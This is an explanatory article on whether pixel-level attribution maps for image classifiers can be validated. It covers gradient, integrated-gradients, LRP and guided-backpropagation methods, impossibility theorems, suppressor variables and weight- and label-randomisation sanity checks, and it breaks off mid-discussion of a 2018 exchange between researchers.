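# Can pixel-level attribution maps be validated? Sanity checks, planted artifacts and reconstruction noise

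## What an attribution map is and what it claims

An attribution map gives each pixel in an image a score, which is meant to measure how much that pixel mattered to the output of an image model. The model is usually a neural network that sorts photographs or medical scans into classes. Software shows the scores as colours over the image, so most people know attribution maps as heatmaps. Researchers often call them saliency maps. Engineers use them to catch models that reach the right answer for a bad reason. A doctor may see one beside an automated reading of a scan, as a hint about which part of the scan produced the result.

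In a well-known example, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the image statistically and passes the summary to a linear model. They recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. But their attribution maps differed. The network's high scores were on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were on a small copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed for almost a decade.

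The researchers then cut the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. The Fisher vector classifier also reported a horse when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow. The map had been a useful clue, but the edits are the convincing evidence, and anyone who suspected the tag could have made them without a map. *Saliency Maps* (Sankaran, 2026) recounts a similar medical case, reported by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee in 2021, in which a network that sorted chest X-rays into COVID-19 and healthy had picked up on a hospital's tag in the corner of the film.

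### How the main methods work

For an image $x$ with pixels $x_i$, let $S_c(x)$ be the score that the model gives to class $c$. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines an attribution method as one that gives every pixel a number $R_i$, the pixel's contribution to $S_c$. In many methods, $R_i$ is positive if the pixel raised the score and negative if it lowered the score.

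The simplest choice is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the score:

$$R_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

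A large value marks a pixel where a small change would alter the score a lot. One backward pass through the network computes the whole map.

Gradient times input multiplies each signed derivative by the pixel's value: $R_i = x_i \cdot \partial S_c(x)/\partial x_i$. Ancona and colleagues justify the extra factor with a toy model of savings, in which two investments grow into a final capital of $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. If someone puts 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 of the final capital and the second only 100, even though the second has the larger gradient (10 against 1.05). The product measures the effect of the money already invested, rather than the effect of adding one more unit. Because of the multiplication, a pixel with the value zero always scores zero, however much the model depends on it.

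Both methods fail where the network's response has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example built from the ReLU, a standard network component that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. The function is $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. It climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the input has plainly lifted the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, to the real image:

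$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average slope is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the score. In general, the attributions add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. The method requires choosing a baseline and evaluating the network about 20 to 300 times.

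Raw gradient maps look speckled. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with different random noise added: $R_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_b \partial S_c(x + \epsilon_b)/\partial x_i$. The averaged maps are sharper. *SmoothGrad* (2017) conjectures that this is because the speckle comes from gradients that fluctuate between near-identical images, but says there may be other causes.

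Guided backpropagation produces clean pictures by changing the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at every ReLU whose input was negative. The guided version also discards any negative signal arriving from the layer above, so the result is no longer the derivative of the function the network computes.

The horse maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. It begins with the output score and hands it down layer by layer. Each unit $j$ divides its share $R_j$ among the units $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

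$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ times the weight of its connection to $j$. The scores in every layer have the same total, so the pixel scores add up to the output. Ancona and colleagues proved that one common variant of LRP is identical to gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs.

Grad-CAM computes its map at a network's last convolutional layer rather than at the pixels. That layer outputs coarse grids $A^k$, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. Software then enlarges the result to the size of the image, so the fine detail in a Grad-CAM overlay comes from interpolation.

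Occlusion needs no access to the model's internals. It covers a patch $p$ of the image, for instance with a grey square, and records how far the score drops: $R_p = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered})$. The size of the square affects the map a good deal. In one example from Ancona and colleagues, only the larger squares produced a map centred on the main subject.

That dependence on a setting is typical. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every such method rests on an assumption its user may never see, such as the baseline, the path, the kind of perturbation or the rule for passing credit down. They cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

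A second way to make a heatmap uses no classifier score. Engineers train a network only on normal images, such as brain scans of healthy people. The first half of the network compresses an image into a compact internal representation, and the second half, the decoder, turns that representation back into an image. Given a scan with a tumour, the decoder should produce roughly the same brain without the tumour, because it was never trained to reproduce one. Subtracting the reconstruction from the original, pixel by pixel, gives a difference map in which the tumour should stand out. The map also includes any errors the decoder makes on ordinary tissue. Another version of the method subtracts an edited copy of the image instead.

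### Three claims in one picture

A bright region on any of these maps can be read in at least three ways. It could mean that the output would change if these pixels changed slightly (sensitivity), that the model used this region to produce its output (reliance), or that this region differs from what normal images contain (departure). All three look the same on the screen, and people easily confuse them, but each can be true without the others.

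The arcade game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, provides an example of sensitivity without reliance. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained networks to play it and found that the gradient maps peaked around the ball rather than on it. In their explanation, these are the spots where the ball would have to be to change the predicted reward the most. The maps were right about sensitivity, but someone who read them as showing reliance would conclude that the networks relied on empty parts of the screen. LRP put its scores on the ball itself and, later in training, on the tunnel that the networks had learned to cut through the bricks. The gradient maps left the tunnel blank. The researchers count this in favour of LRP, but they measured how much of the score fell on objects a human player would name, and this measure favours maps that look right to people.

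The flat function above is the reverse case, where the function relies on its input without being sensitive to it. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) makes the same distinction for text models. A model may be sensitive to a word, but whether that word was important for this prediction still depends on the actual word.

What departs from normal in a picture can differ just as easily from what a classifier relies on. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes an anomaly detector for which ordinary ImageNet photographs were the normal class and the PASCAL horses were the anomalies. Its heatmaps marked the watermark on some horse pictures, and bars, grids and fences on others. Tags in the corner are unusual among ordinary photographs, but the deep network in the earlier comparison did not rely on them, so a correct map of what is unusual in these pictures would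 have been a wrong map of what that network used. (The example is imperfect because the detector had horse photographs to learn from, so its heatmaps partly show its own reliance, and because it does not use a decoder.) A classifier can also rely on something that is not unusual. The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mainly by the water in the lower half of the picture. Water is normal in photographs of boats, so a difference map from a decoder trained on such photographs should leave it blank.

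So testing one reading of a map doesn't settle the others. If someone nudges each pixel and compares the change in output with the map, a gradient map passes exactly, because the gradient is by definition the response to a tiny nudge. It passes even in the flat example, where it gives the only input a score of zero. Cutting out the copyright tag confirmed that one classifier relied on it, but the test would have given the same result if every photograph in the world had a tag. A difference map might outline every tumour in a hospital's archive while a separate classifier, trained on the same scans, relies on the hospital's tag.

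Many tests of whether a model relies on the highlighted pixels remove or restore those pixels and observe the output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that these tests establish whether the pixels control the output, but not whether the model reaches its output for the altered image by the same internal route as for the original.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most of the debate about attribution maps concerns reliance, and it uses two easily confused terms, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what the model actually used, while plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a person, whatever the model used. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out this distinction for language software. It gives the example of a program that learns from human-written explanations to explain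 another model's decisions. The program's explanations will sound convincing, but nothing ties them to those decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

The map that put its scores on the copyright tag was implausible but, judging by the edited photographs, faithful. People investigate a map like that, but a plausible, unfaithful map is harder to catch because nothing about it looks wrong. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a network to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and applied seven attribution methods to it. Most of the class-specific methods marked the lesion in malignant scans. The researchers then hid patches of each test scan in a map's order of importance and tracked the fall in the network's confidence. With a more faithful map, confidence should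 fall sooner, leaving a smaller area under the confidence curve. The area was 0.336 for the best two methods, about 0.447 for the worst, and 0.512 for a random order. Maps that a radiologist might have found equally acceptable differed widely in how well they predicted the network's behaviour.

This network was right on only 57% of the test scans. Poolpol and colleagues argue that this does not invalidate the experiment, because faithfulness concerns the model as it is, not the task it was supposed to learn. That seems correct, and it implies that a faithful map of a poor model should often look strange. Early work tended to confuse faithfulness to the model with success at the task. Simonyan and colleagues wrote that one can expect high-gradient pixels to lie on the object, and they entered their maps in a 2013 contest for locating objects, with an error of 46.4% against the winner's 29.9%.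 The contest was a reasonable test of a system meant to find objects, but as a test of faithfulness it would penalize any map that correctly showed a model using the background.

### The missing answer key

In most image recognition tasks, people can write down the right answers beforehand. For example, they can draw a box around each horse and check whether a program's boxes match. But nobody can mark the pixels that a trained network used, because training adjusts the network's weights automatically and doesn't record what they respond to. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran into this problem with their own network, the one that had behaved so well on horses. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that fills out the borders of non-square pictures. The researchers missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, and found it when a program sorted the heatmaps into clusters.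 When they changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) attributes the difficulty to a decision process that nobody can observe directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions and may disagree. That description doesn't quite fit a network with open weights, since anyone can inspect every multiplication it performs. But those calculations don't determine how to divide the credit among the pixels, and there may be no single correct way to do that. For example, the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ outputs 1 when $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 3. With a baseline of zero for both inputs, integrated gradients assigns all of the output to $x_1$, the input that sets the limit, while the Shapley value, a rule from the economics of cost sharing, assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who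 invented integrated gradients and give this example, acknowledge that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

Sarpong and Commey go further and hold that asking which of two maps is correct is usually an ill-posed question. They are probably right about the exact division of credit. But whether the Fisher vector classifier still detects the horse without the tag has a definite answer, and a map with all its scores on the horse's head would have misled anyone trying to predict it. A validation can hope to use facts like this, about how the output responds to a particular change.

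When a map does badly in a test, the map may be wrong, the model may be behaving oddly, or the test may have produced an image unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish these causes. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, for example, integrated gradients marked part of a leaf. A score for staying inside the butterfly's outline would count the leaf as an error, though the network may well have used it. They turned to mathematical axioms instead. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) advises researchers not to claim faithfulness until someone solves the problem of ground truth. Taken strictly, this advice would rule out nearly every claim of success for a method.

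Researchers have mostly continued to test attribution maps, using indirect methods. Some prove what an attribution method can and cannot guarantee. Others run randomisation tests, which scramble a model's weights or training labels and check that the map changes, or removal tests, which replace the highlighted pixels and check that the model's output changes. Some plant an artifact in the training images so that they know which pixels a map should highlight. Difference maps can be checked on scans of healthy people, where an ideal map would be empty. Researchers also compare maps with radiologists' markings and run experiments on people who use the maps, but these methods test plausibility and usefulness more than faithfulness.

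## Mathematical results on what attribution can show

An axiom here is a property that an attribution method has or lacks regardless of the network, so it can be checked mathematically without knowing the correct scores. Three axioms from Sundararajan and colleagues recur in defences of attribution methods. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. Sensitivity has two parts. If the image and the baseline differ in only one pixel and give different outputs, that pixel must get a nonzero score, and a pixel that the function ignores must get zero. The plain gradient fails the first part on $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, because it measures only the effect of small changes and this function is flat above $x = 1$. Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same map, even if their layers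 are arranged differently.

Integrated gradients satisfy all three conditions, but so does a useless method that divides the change in the output equally among all the pixels the function depends on. The shares add up to the total change, ignored pixels get nothing, and the layout of the network makes no difference. An image classifier usually depends at least slightly on every pixel, so this method would return a uniform grey rectangle for every photograph.

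A further axiom, linearity, excludes the grey rectangle. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its map must be the same weighted sum of their maps. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) worked out how much maps can vary under completeness, linearity and the second half of sensitivity. For a linear model, the map must be the gradient times the distance from the baseline. For a smooth model, the map can deviate from that. If similar models get similar maps, the deviation has a bound that depends on the number of inputs and the largest curvature of the function. They suggest that the known faults of gradient times input may therefore carry over to every method of this family. The bound is loose for real networks, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs and a ReLU network has kinks, where the curvature has no limit.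 This leaves room for complete, linear methods to disagree, as integrated gradients and the Shapley value do on $\min(x_1, x_2)$.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives four sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. This uniqueness doesn't show that the axioms are the right requirements. Sarpong and Commey accept this and see it as an advantage, because choosing a method then means choosing which axioms to keep, which turns a dispute that no experiment could resolve into an open modelling decision. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that axioms of this sort are meaningful sanity checks but don't define what makes an explanation correct or fit for a purpose.

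### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that completeness and linearity can hinder users from learning what they want from a map. Their theorem covers integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that approximates Shapley values. They consider a user who wants to know how the output responds when one input moves within some distance $\delta$ of its current value, for instance whether the output rises or falls, or whether it responds at all.

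In a one-pixel example, the pixel's brightness is 0.5 and the baseline is black, or 0. Model A computes $2x$. Model B computes $3x$ up to a brightness of 0.4 and $2 - 2x$ above that. Both models output 0 for a black pixel and 1 for the actual one. Because there is only one input, completeness requires its attribution to be $f(0.5) - f(0) = 1$ for both models. Yet brightening the pixel slightly raises A's output and lowers B's. Changing A to compute $1 - x/2$ below 0.4 reduces its attribution from 1 to 0, even though its output is unchanged near the pixel's actual brightness.

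The proof extends this to any number of inputs by using models that, near the value in question, depend on only one input. Linearity reduces the attribution of that input to the one-input case, and completeness then fixes it as the output at the image minus the average output over the baseline. Changing the function far from the image can therefore give that input any attribution without changing the model's local behaviour. So for any two local behaviours, there are two models that show them but have the same attribution, and a user who sees only the attribution cannot tell them apart. If a decision rule is guaranteed to detect a certain behaviour with probability 0.9, there is a model without that behaviour for which the rule raises a false alarm with probability at least 0.9. The rule's guarantee is therefore no better than that of flipping a weighted coin.

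The theorem assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, as a black image normally does. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain the bent functions, which holds for ReLU networks of moderate size.

The second assumption is the most open to challenge, because it concerns every function that a network could represent, and training may never produce the ones that cause trouble. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a method without one may still do well in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the problem also affects ordinary functions and trained networks. For the simple family $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the slope of the function between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on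 each of three image collections (handwritten digits, clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10), changed sampled pixels by up to a tenth of their range, and checked whether the maps predicted the response. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing. On images, however, so were the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around the image. The theorem doesn't cover those three, so it cannot be the whole explanation. The experiment also tested only single pixels, which people rarely use a heatmap to judge, and a network's response to one pixel may be too faint to predict. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but the experiment did not test them.

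We can still test directly how a model responds to changes in its input. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient correctly shows this response if the change is small enough. For larger changes, they recommend running the model on many altered inputs. Testing whether changes of 5% in ten watermark pixels can move the output by more than 1% takes about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90% with no false alarms, provided that the output never changes faster than the input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Occlusion is a crude version of the same approach that accurately measures only the effect of turning a given patch grey.

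### Later theorems

The gradient succeeds only very locally. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much an explanation narrows down the function as a whole. They start with all the functions the model might be, keep those that match its prediction at one point, and then keep only those that also share its explanation there. They call the explanation informative if the last step leaves a less complex set, where complexity means roughly the ability to fit random labels. If all they know about the model is that it is differentiable, a gradient is uninformative. Intuitively, this is because almost any smooth function can be bent in a tiny region to have the required slope at one point without changing elsewhere. A gradient becomes informative if the function's slope and curvature are known to be small, or if the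 explanation is guaranteed to hold over a whole neighbourhood.

Günther and colleagues study tabular data and leave images to later research. As a suggestive parallel, they mention that image networks trained to resist small perturbations often have gradient maps that people can read, while the maps of ordinary networks look like noise. If a developer could prove that a network was smooth, its maps would be more useful.

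*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that it puts every pair of features in order. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, and that of two equally accurate networks, one relies on the left pixel and the other on the right. A ranking that orders the pixels faithfully must differ between the networks, so it is not stable. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the two pixels tied, which makes the ranking incomplete. This matters to anyone who hopes to learn about a disease from a map, because retraining the network could move the highlights. It matters less to someone studying one particular network, who does not need the ranking to stay the same after retraining.

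### Guided backpropagation redraws the image

Those theorems apply to any model in a large class. Guided backpropagation has a more specific fault, which *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) traced to the step that makes the method's maps clean.

They analysed a small convolutional network with random weights. It compares each patch $y$ of the image with many random filters $w$. A filter fires if its inner product with the patch is positive, and a final layer adds up the responses with random weights to produce the class scores. In an ordinary gradient map, each patch receives the sum of the filters that fired on it, multiplied by their final weights. Half of those weights are negative, so the sum cancels out into noise, which is the right answer for a network that has learned nothing. Guided backpropagation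 throws the negative ones away. What remains is a positive mixture of filters that all point, at least loosely, in the direction of the patch. When there are many of them, their sideways components cancel and the average points along the patch:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,\mathbb{1}(w^\top y > 0)\,\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

Here $c$ is the standard deviation of the filter weights. Putting the patches back in their places gives approximately the original image, and the result is the same for every class. This works with a realistic number of filters only if they are small. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, about a thousand are enough to keep the error under 0.1.

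The theorem assumes random weights, so it does not apply directly to a trained network, for which Nie and colleagues combine theory with observation. Trained filters respond to edges and other patterns and block patches that lack them, so the map recovers only part of the image and resembles a drawing of its outlines. In VGG-16, a widely used photograph classifier, the selection of patches hardly depended on the class. When Nie and colleagues altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby (a tall fur hat), the gradient map changed a great deal but the guided map barely changed. A guided map can therefore give some idea of which patterns the early layers let through, but very little idea of why the network chose one class over another.

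### Propagation rules that lose the later layers

Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation have a similar weakness for a different reason. The basic LRP rule divides a unit's credit in proportion to contributions that may be positive or negative. A popular variant, the $z^+$ rule, counts only the positive ones:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+}\,R_j$$

Each layer then multiplies the vector of credits by a matrix without negative entries. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) proved in *When Explanations Lie* that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix. A rank-one matrix sends every vector to a multiple of the same vector, so the same pattern comes out at the bottom whatever credits enter at the top.

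A network with two units per layer shows how the maps for different classes converge. Suppose that in every layer the first unit passes 70% of its credit to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes on 40% and 60%. The credit starts either all on "cat", $(1, 0)$, or all on "dog", $(0, 1)$. One layer down, the credits are $(0.7, 0.3)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$. After three layers they are $(0.583, 0.417)$ and $(0.556, 0.444)$, and each further layer removes another 70% of the remaining difference. Software usually rescales a map before showing it, so a difference in overall size would not distinguish the maps either.

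A real network has finitely many layers, and convolutions mix credit only between neighbouring positions, so the theorem alone isn't enough to tell how severe the problem is in practice. Sixt and colleagues measured this by feeding two random credit vectors into the top of a network and comparing what reached the lower layers. In VGG-16 and ResNet-50, nearly all the modified rules they tried brought the two vectors to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. With the $z^+$ rule, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical for the same picture. This convergence is why such maps fail a randomisation test of the later layers.

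Negative credit prevents the collapse. The basic LRP rule avoids it because, in a plain ReLU network, the rule equals gradient times input. DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference image, also avoids it by letting positive and negative credit mix. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, DeepLIFT collapsed too. One common compromise uses the basic rule for the final layers and a positive-leaning rule below them. In VGG-16, changing the class then brightens or dims whole regions of the map but leaves the fine detail within them the same. A collapsed map may still be harmless if low-level features do determine the output. Sixt and colleagues give the example of Alzheimer's disease, which affects the whole brain. Avoiding the collapse shows only that information about the output can reach the pixels, not that the map is faithful.

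### An input that carries no information

In the last group of results, the attribution method works exactly as intended and the argument is about what the answer means. The example needs only two inputs. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use it to test a long list of methods. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let $d$ be a disturbance that has nothing to do with the label:

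$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

As an illustration, $x_1$ could be the brightness of a pixel where a lesion may be, $x_2$ a pixel of plain background, and $d$ the scanner's brightness setting that day. A model that sees only $x_2$ can do no better than chance. A model that sees only $x_1$ goes wrong when the disturbance is large. But a model that sees both can subtract one from the other:

$$x_1 - x_2 = (y + d) - d = y$$

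The model $x_1 - x_2$ is always right. Its weights are 1 and −1, so a gradient map that shows absolute values colours the two pixels equally. Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor, because subtracting it removes noise from another input.

A signed map can put all the apparent evidence for a label on the background pixel, while the lesion pixel seems to count against the label. For a linear model, gradient times input and integrated gradients with a black baseline both give each pixel its weight times its value. If $y = 1$ and $d = 3$, the lesion and background pixels are 4 and 3, and their scores are 4 and −3. If $y = 1$ and $d = -3$, the pixels are −2 and −3, and their scores are −2 and 3, so only the background pixel has a positive score. Both maps are complete, since the scores in each add up to 1.

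Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a more general version, in which the noise in the two inputs has correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$. In magnitude, the best model's weight on the suppressor is $|c|\,s_1/s_2$ times its weight on the informative input. This ratio can exceed 2, so keeping only the highest scores does not solve the problem. The gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all gave the suppressor a nonzero score. Removal tests did too, which is a bigger problem because people use them to check the maps. In the simple example, replacing $x_2$ with zero changes the model's output from $y$ to $y + d$, which lowers its accuracy. The methods that gave the suppressor exactly zero all used the statistics of the data as well as the model. One of them, the pattern method, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the simple example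 that output is $y$, which covaries with $x_1$ but not with $x_2$.

Haufe and colleagues argue that the weight of −1 on $x_2$ is misleading for almost every purpose people have in mind. A radiologist who sees the background highlighted may reject a perfect model. An auditor who finds weight on a protected attribute in a hiring model may suspect discrimination when the model is subtracting that attribute's influence. They even question whether the model "uses" $x_2$, since the model's output is statistically independent of it. They propose the statistical association property, which requires that an input get a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the label. *Feature salience* (2026) applies the argument to watermarks. A network might give weight to a watermark only to cancel its effect on other pixels, and an attribution map alone would not show whether the network is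 doing this or using the watermark as a shortcut.

The opposing view is that the attribution correctly describes the model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared two versions of the Shapley value, one that follows the correlations in the data and one that breaks them. They hold that both are legitimate and that the choice depends on the use. In a model of loan defaults, the version that breaks correlations was much better at finding the changes that would lower an applicant's predicted risk. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the version that follows correlations recovered more of the 40. But in a model of mortality, that version also gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input to the model. Chen and colleagues conclude that the version that breaks correlations, which is true to the model,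 is best for most applications, where the aim is to explain the model itself.

If faithfulness means reflecting what the model used, Chen and colleagues have the better case. Painting over the background pixel changes the output, and a map with a zero there would wrongly imply that it doesn't. But the −1 is correct for edits to that pixel alone and misleading about changes in the world. Turning up the scanner's brightness, for example, changes both pixels together and leaves the output the same, so anyone who takes the −1 to mean that the model is vulnerable to brightness concludes the opposite of what is true. Editing a photograph also cannot by itself show whether a mark is a shortcut or a suppressor, because the output changes in both cases. Telling them apart requires checking whether the mark goes with the label in the training data.

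The statistical association property also has a problem with images. Suppose two pixels are each black or white at random, and the label depends only on whether they match. Neither pixel alone is associated with the label, so a method with this property would have to give both zero attribution, even though together they determine the label. Such cases are not rare, because most of what a network recognises in a photograph is an arrangement of pixels. Martin and Haufe (2026) concede more generally, in *cc-Shapley*, that looking at one input at a time is not enough.

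Their own proposal keeps the combinations and adds knowledge of causes. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the reading, so for a given reading, eating more carbohydrates makes diabetes less likely. The ordinary Shapley value therefore gives carbohydrates a negative score, as if they protected against the disease. The modified version calculates what would happen if someone set the glucose level by hand, and the negative score disappears. This calculation requires a diagram of what causes what, which is much harder to draw for the pixels of a scan than for the breakfast example.

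*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the pattern method to non-linear models. PatternAttribution, an earlier extension to deep networks, was among the rules that Sixt and colleagues found to lose information from the later layers.

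## Tests that scramble the model or slightly change the image

An attribution map that reflects what a model used should change when the model changes a great deal, but stay roughly the same when only an irrelevant detail of the image changes, such as a little camera noise. Randomisation tests check the first requirement, and stability tests, which alter the image slightly, check the second. Both kinds of test are popular because they are easy to run and don't require knowing which pixels the map should highlight.

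### Scrambling the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests attribution maps by replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers and computing the maps again. The weights hold everything the network learned in training, so a map that looks the same after they are replaced cannot help anyone find a fault in the trained network.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" scrambled the weights in two ways. Cascading randomisation started at the output layer and scrambled one more layer down at each step, computing a new map each time, until no trained weights were left. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. Layer-by-layer randomisation scrambled a single layer and left the others as they were, to find out which layers a map depends on. The paper also tested small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten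 digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing).

They compared each new map with the original using four measures. Two were versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which sorts the pixels by score and measures how well the two orders agree, from 1 for the same order to 0 for unrelated ones. One version kept the signs of the scores and the other used absolute values. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small windows in two pictures. The fourth correlates histograms of gradients, which summarise the direction of the edges in each part of a picture. To calibrate the measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, and all four values were very close to zero.

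Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed soon after the scrambling began. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, even when no trained weights were left. Neither did the maps of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to get finer detail. When a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays was tested, its guided map of an X-ray was virtually indistinguishable from the map it gave with random weights. Scrambling one layer at a time led to similar results.

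Whether integrated gradients and gradient times input passed depended on how similarity was measured. When the maps kept their signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. With absolute values it stayed high, as did SSIM, and the shape of a bird was still recognisable in the maps after several blocks had been randomised. Grad-CAM's pass was also unclear, because by SSIM its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

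### Scrambling the labels

In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels instead of changing the weights, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled a 7. They then trained a network until its answers matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images. A network can do this only by memorising the images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. If shuffling the diagnoses of CT scans before training left a map unchanged, the map could not explain anything about how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

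The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly, but most of the digit still had positive scores. Many scores in the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps changed sign, but the digit remained easy to see. An analyst who saw only the memorising network's maps might well have accepted them.

### The comparison with an edge detector

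An edge detector marks where brightness changes sharply in an image. It uses no model or training data, yet its output closely resembled some of the attribution maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. Edges in a photograph often coincide with the object a person would point to, so people can easily mistake an edge map for an explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues show how a network's structure can produce edges by itself. Their example slides one filter $w$ of 3 by 3 pixels over a grey image, passes the results through a ReLU and adds them all up. The gradient at a pixel is

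$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter fired and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area the filter fires either everywhere or nowhere, so all the pixels there get the same value. Near an edge the pattern of ones and zeros is different, and so is the gradient. The edge therefore shows up in the map even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they don't prove it.

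### Signs, black pixels and multiplying by the image

A workshop version of this work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), compared only absolute values and reported that random and trained networks gave similar maps. In *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, objected that the similarity for integrated gradients came from how the maps were compared.

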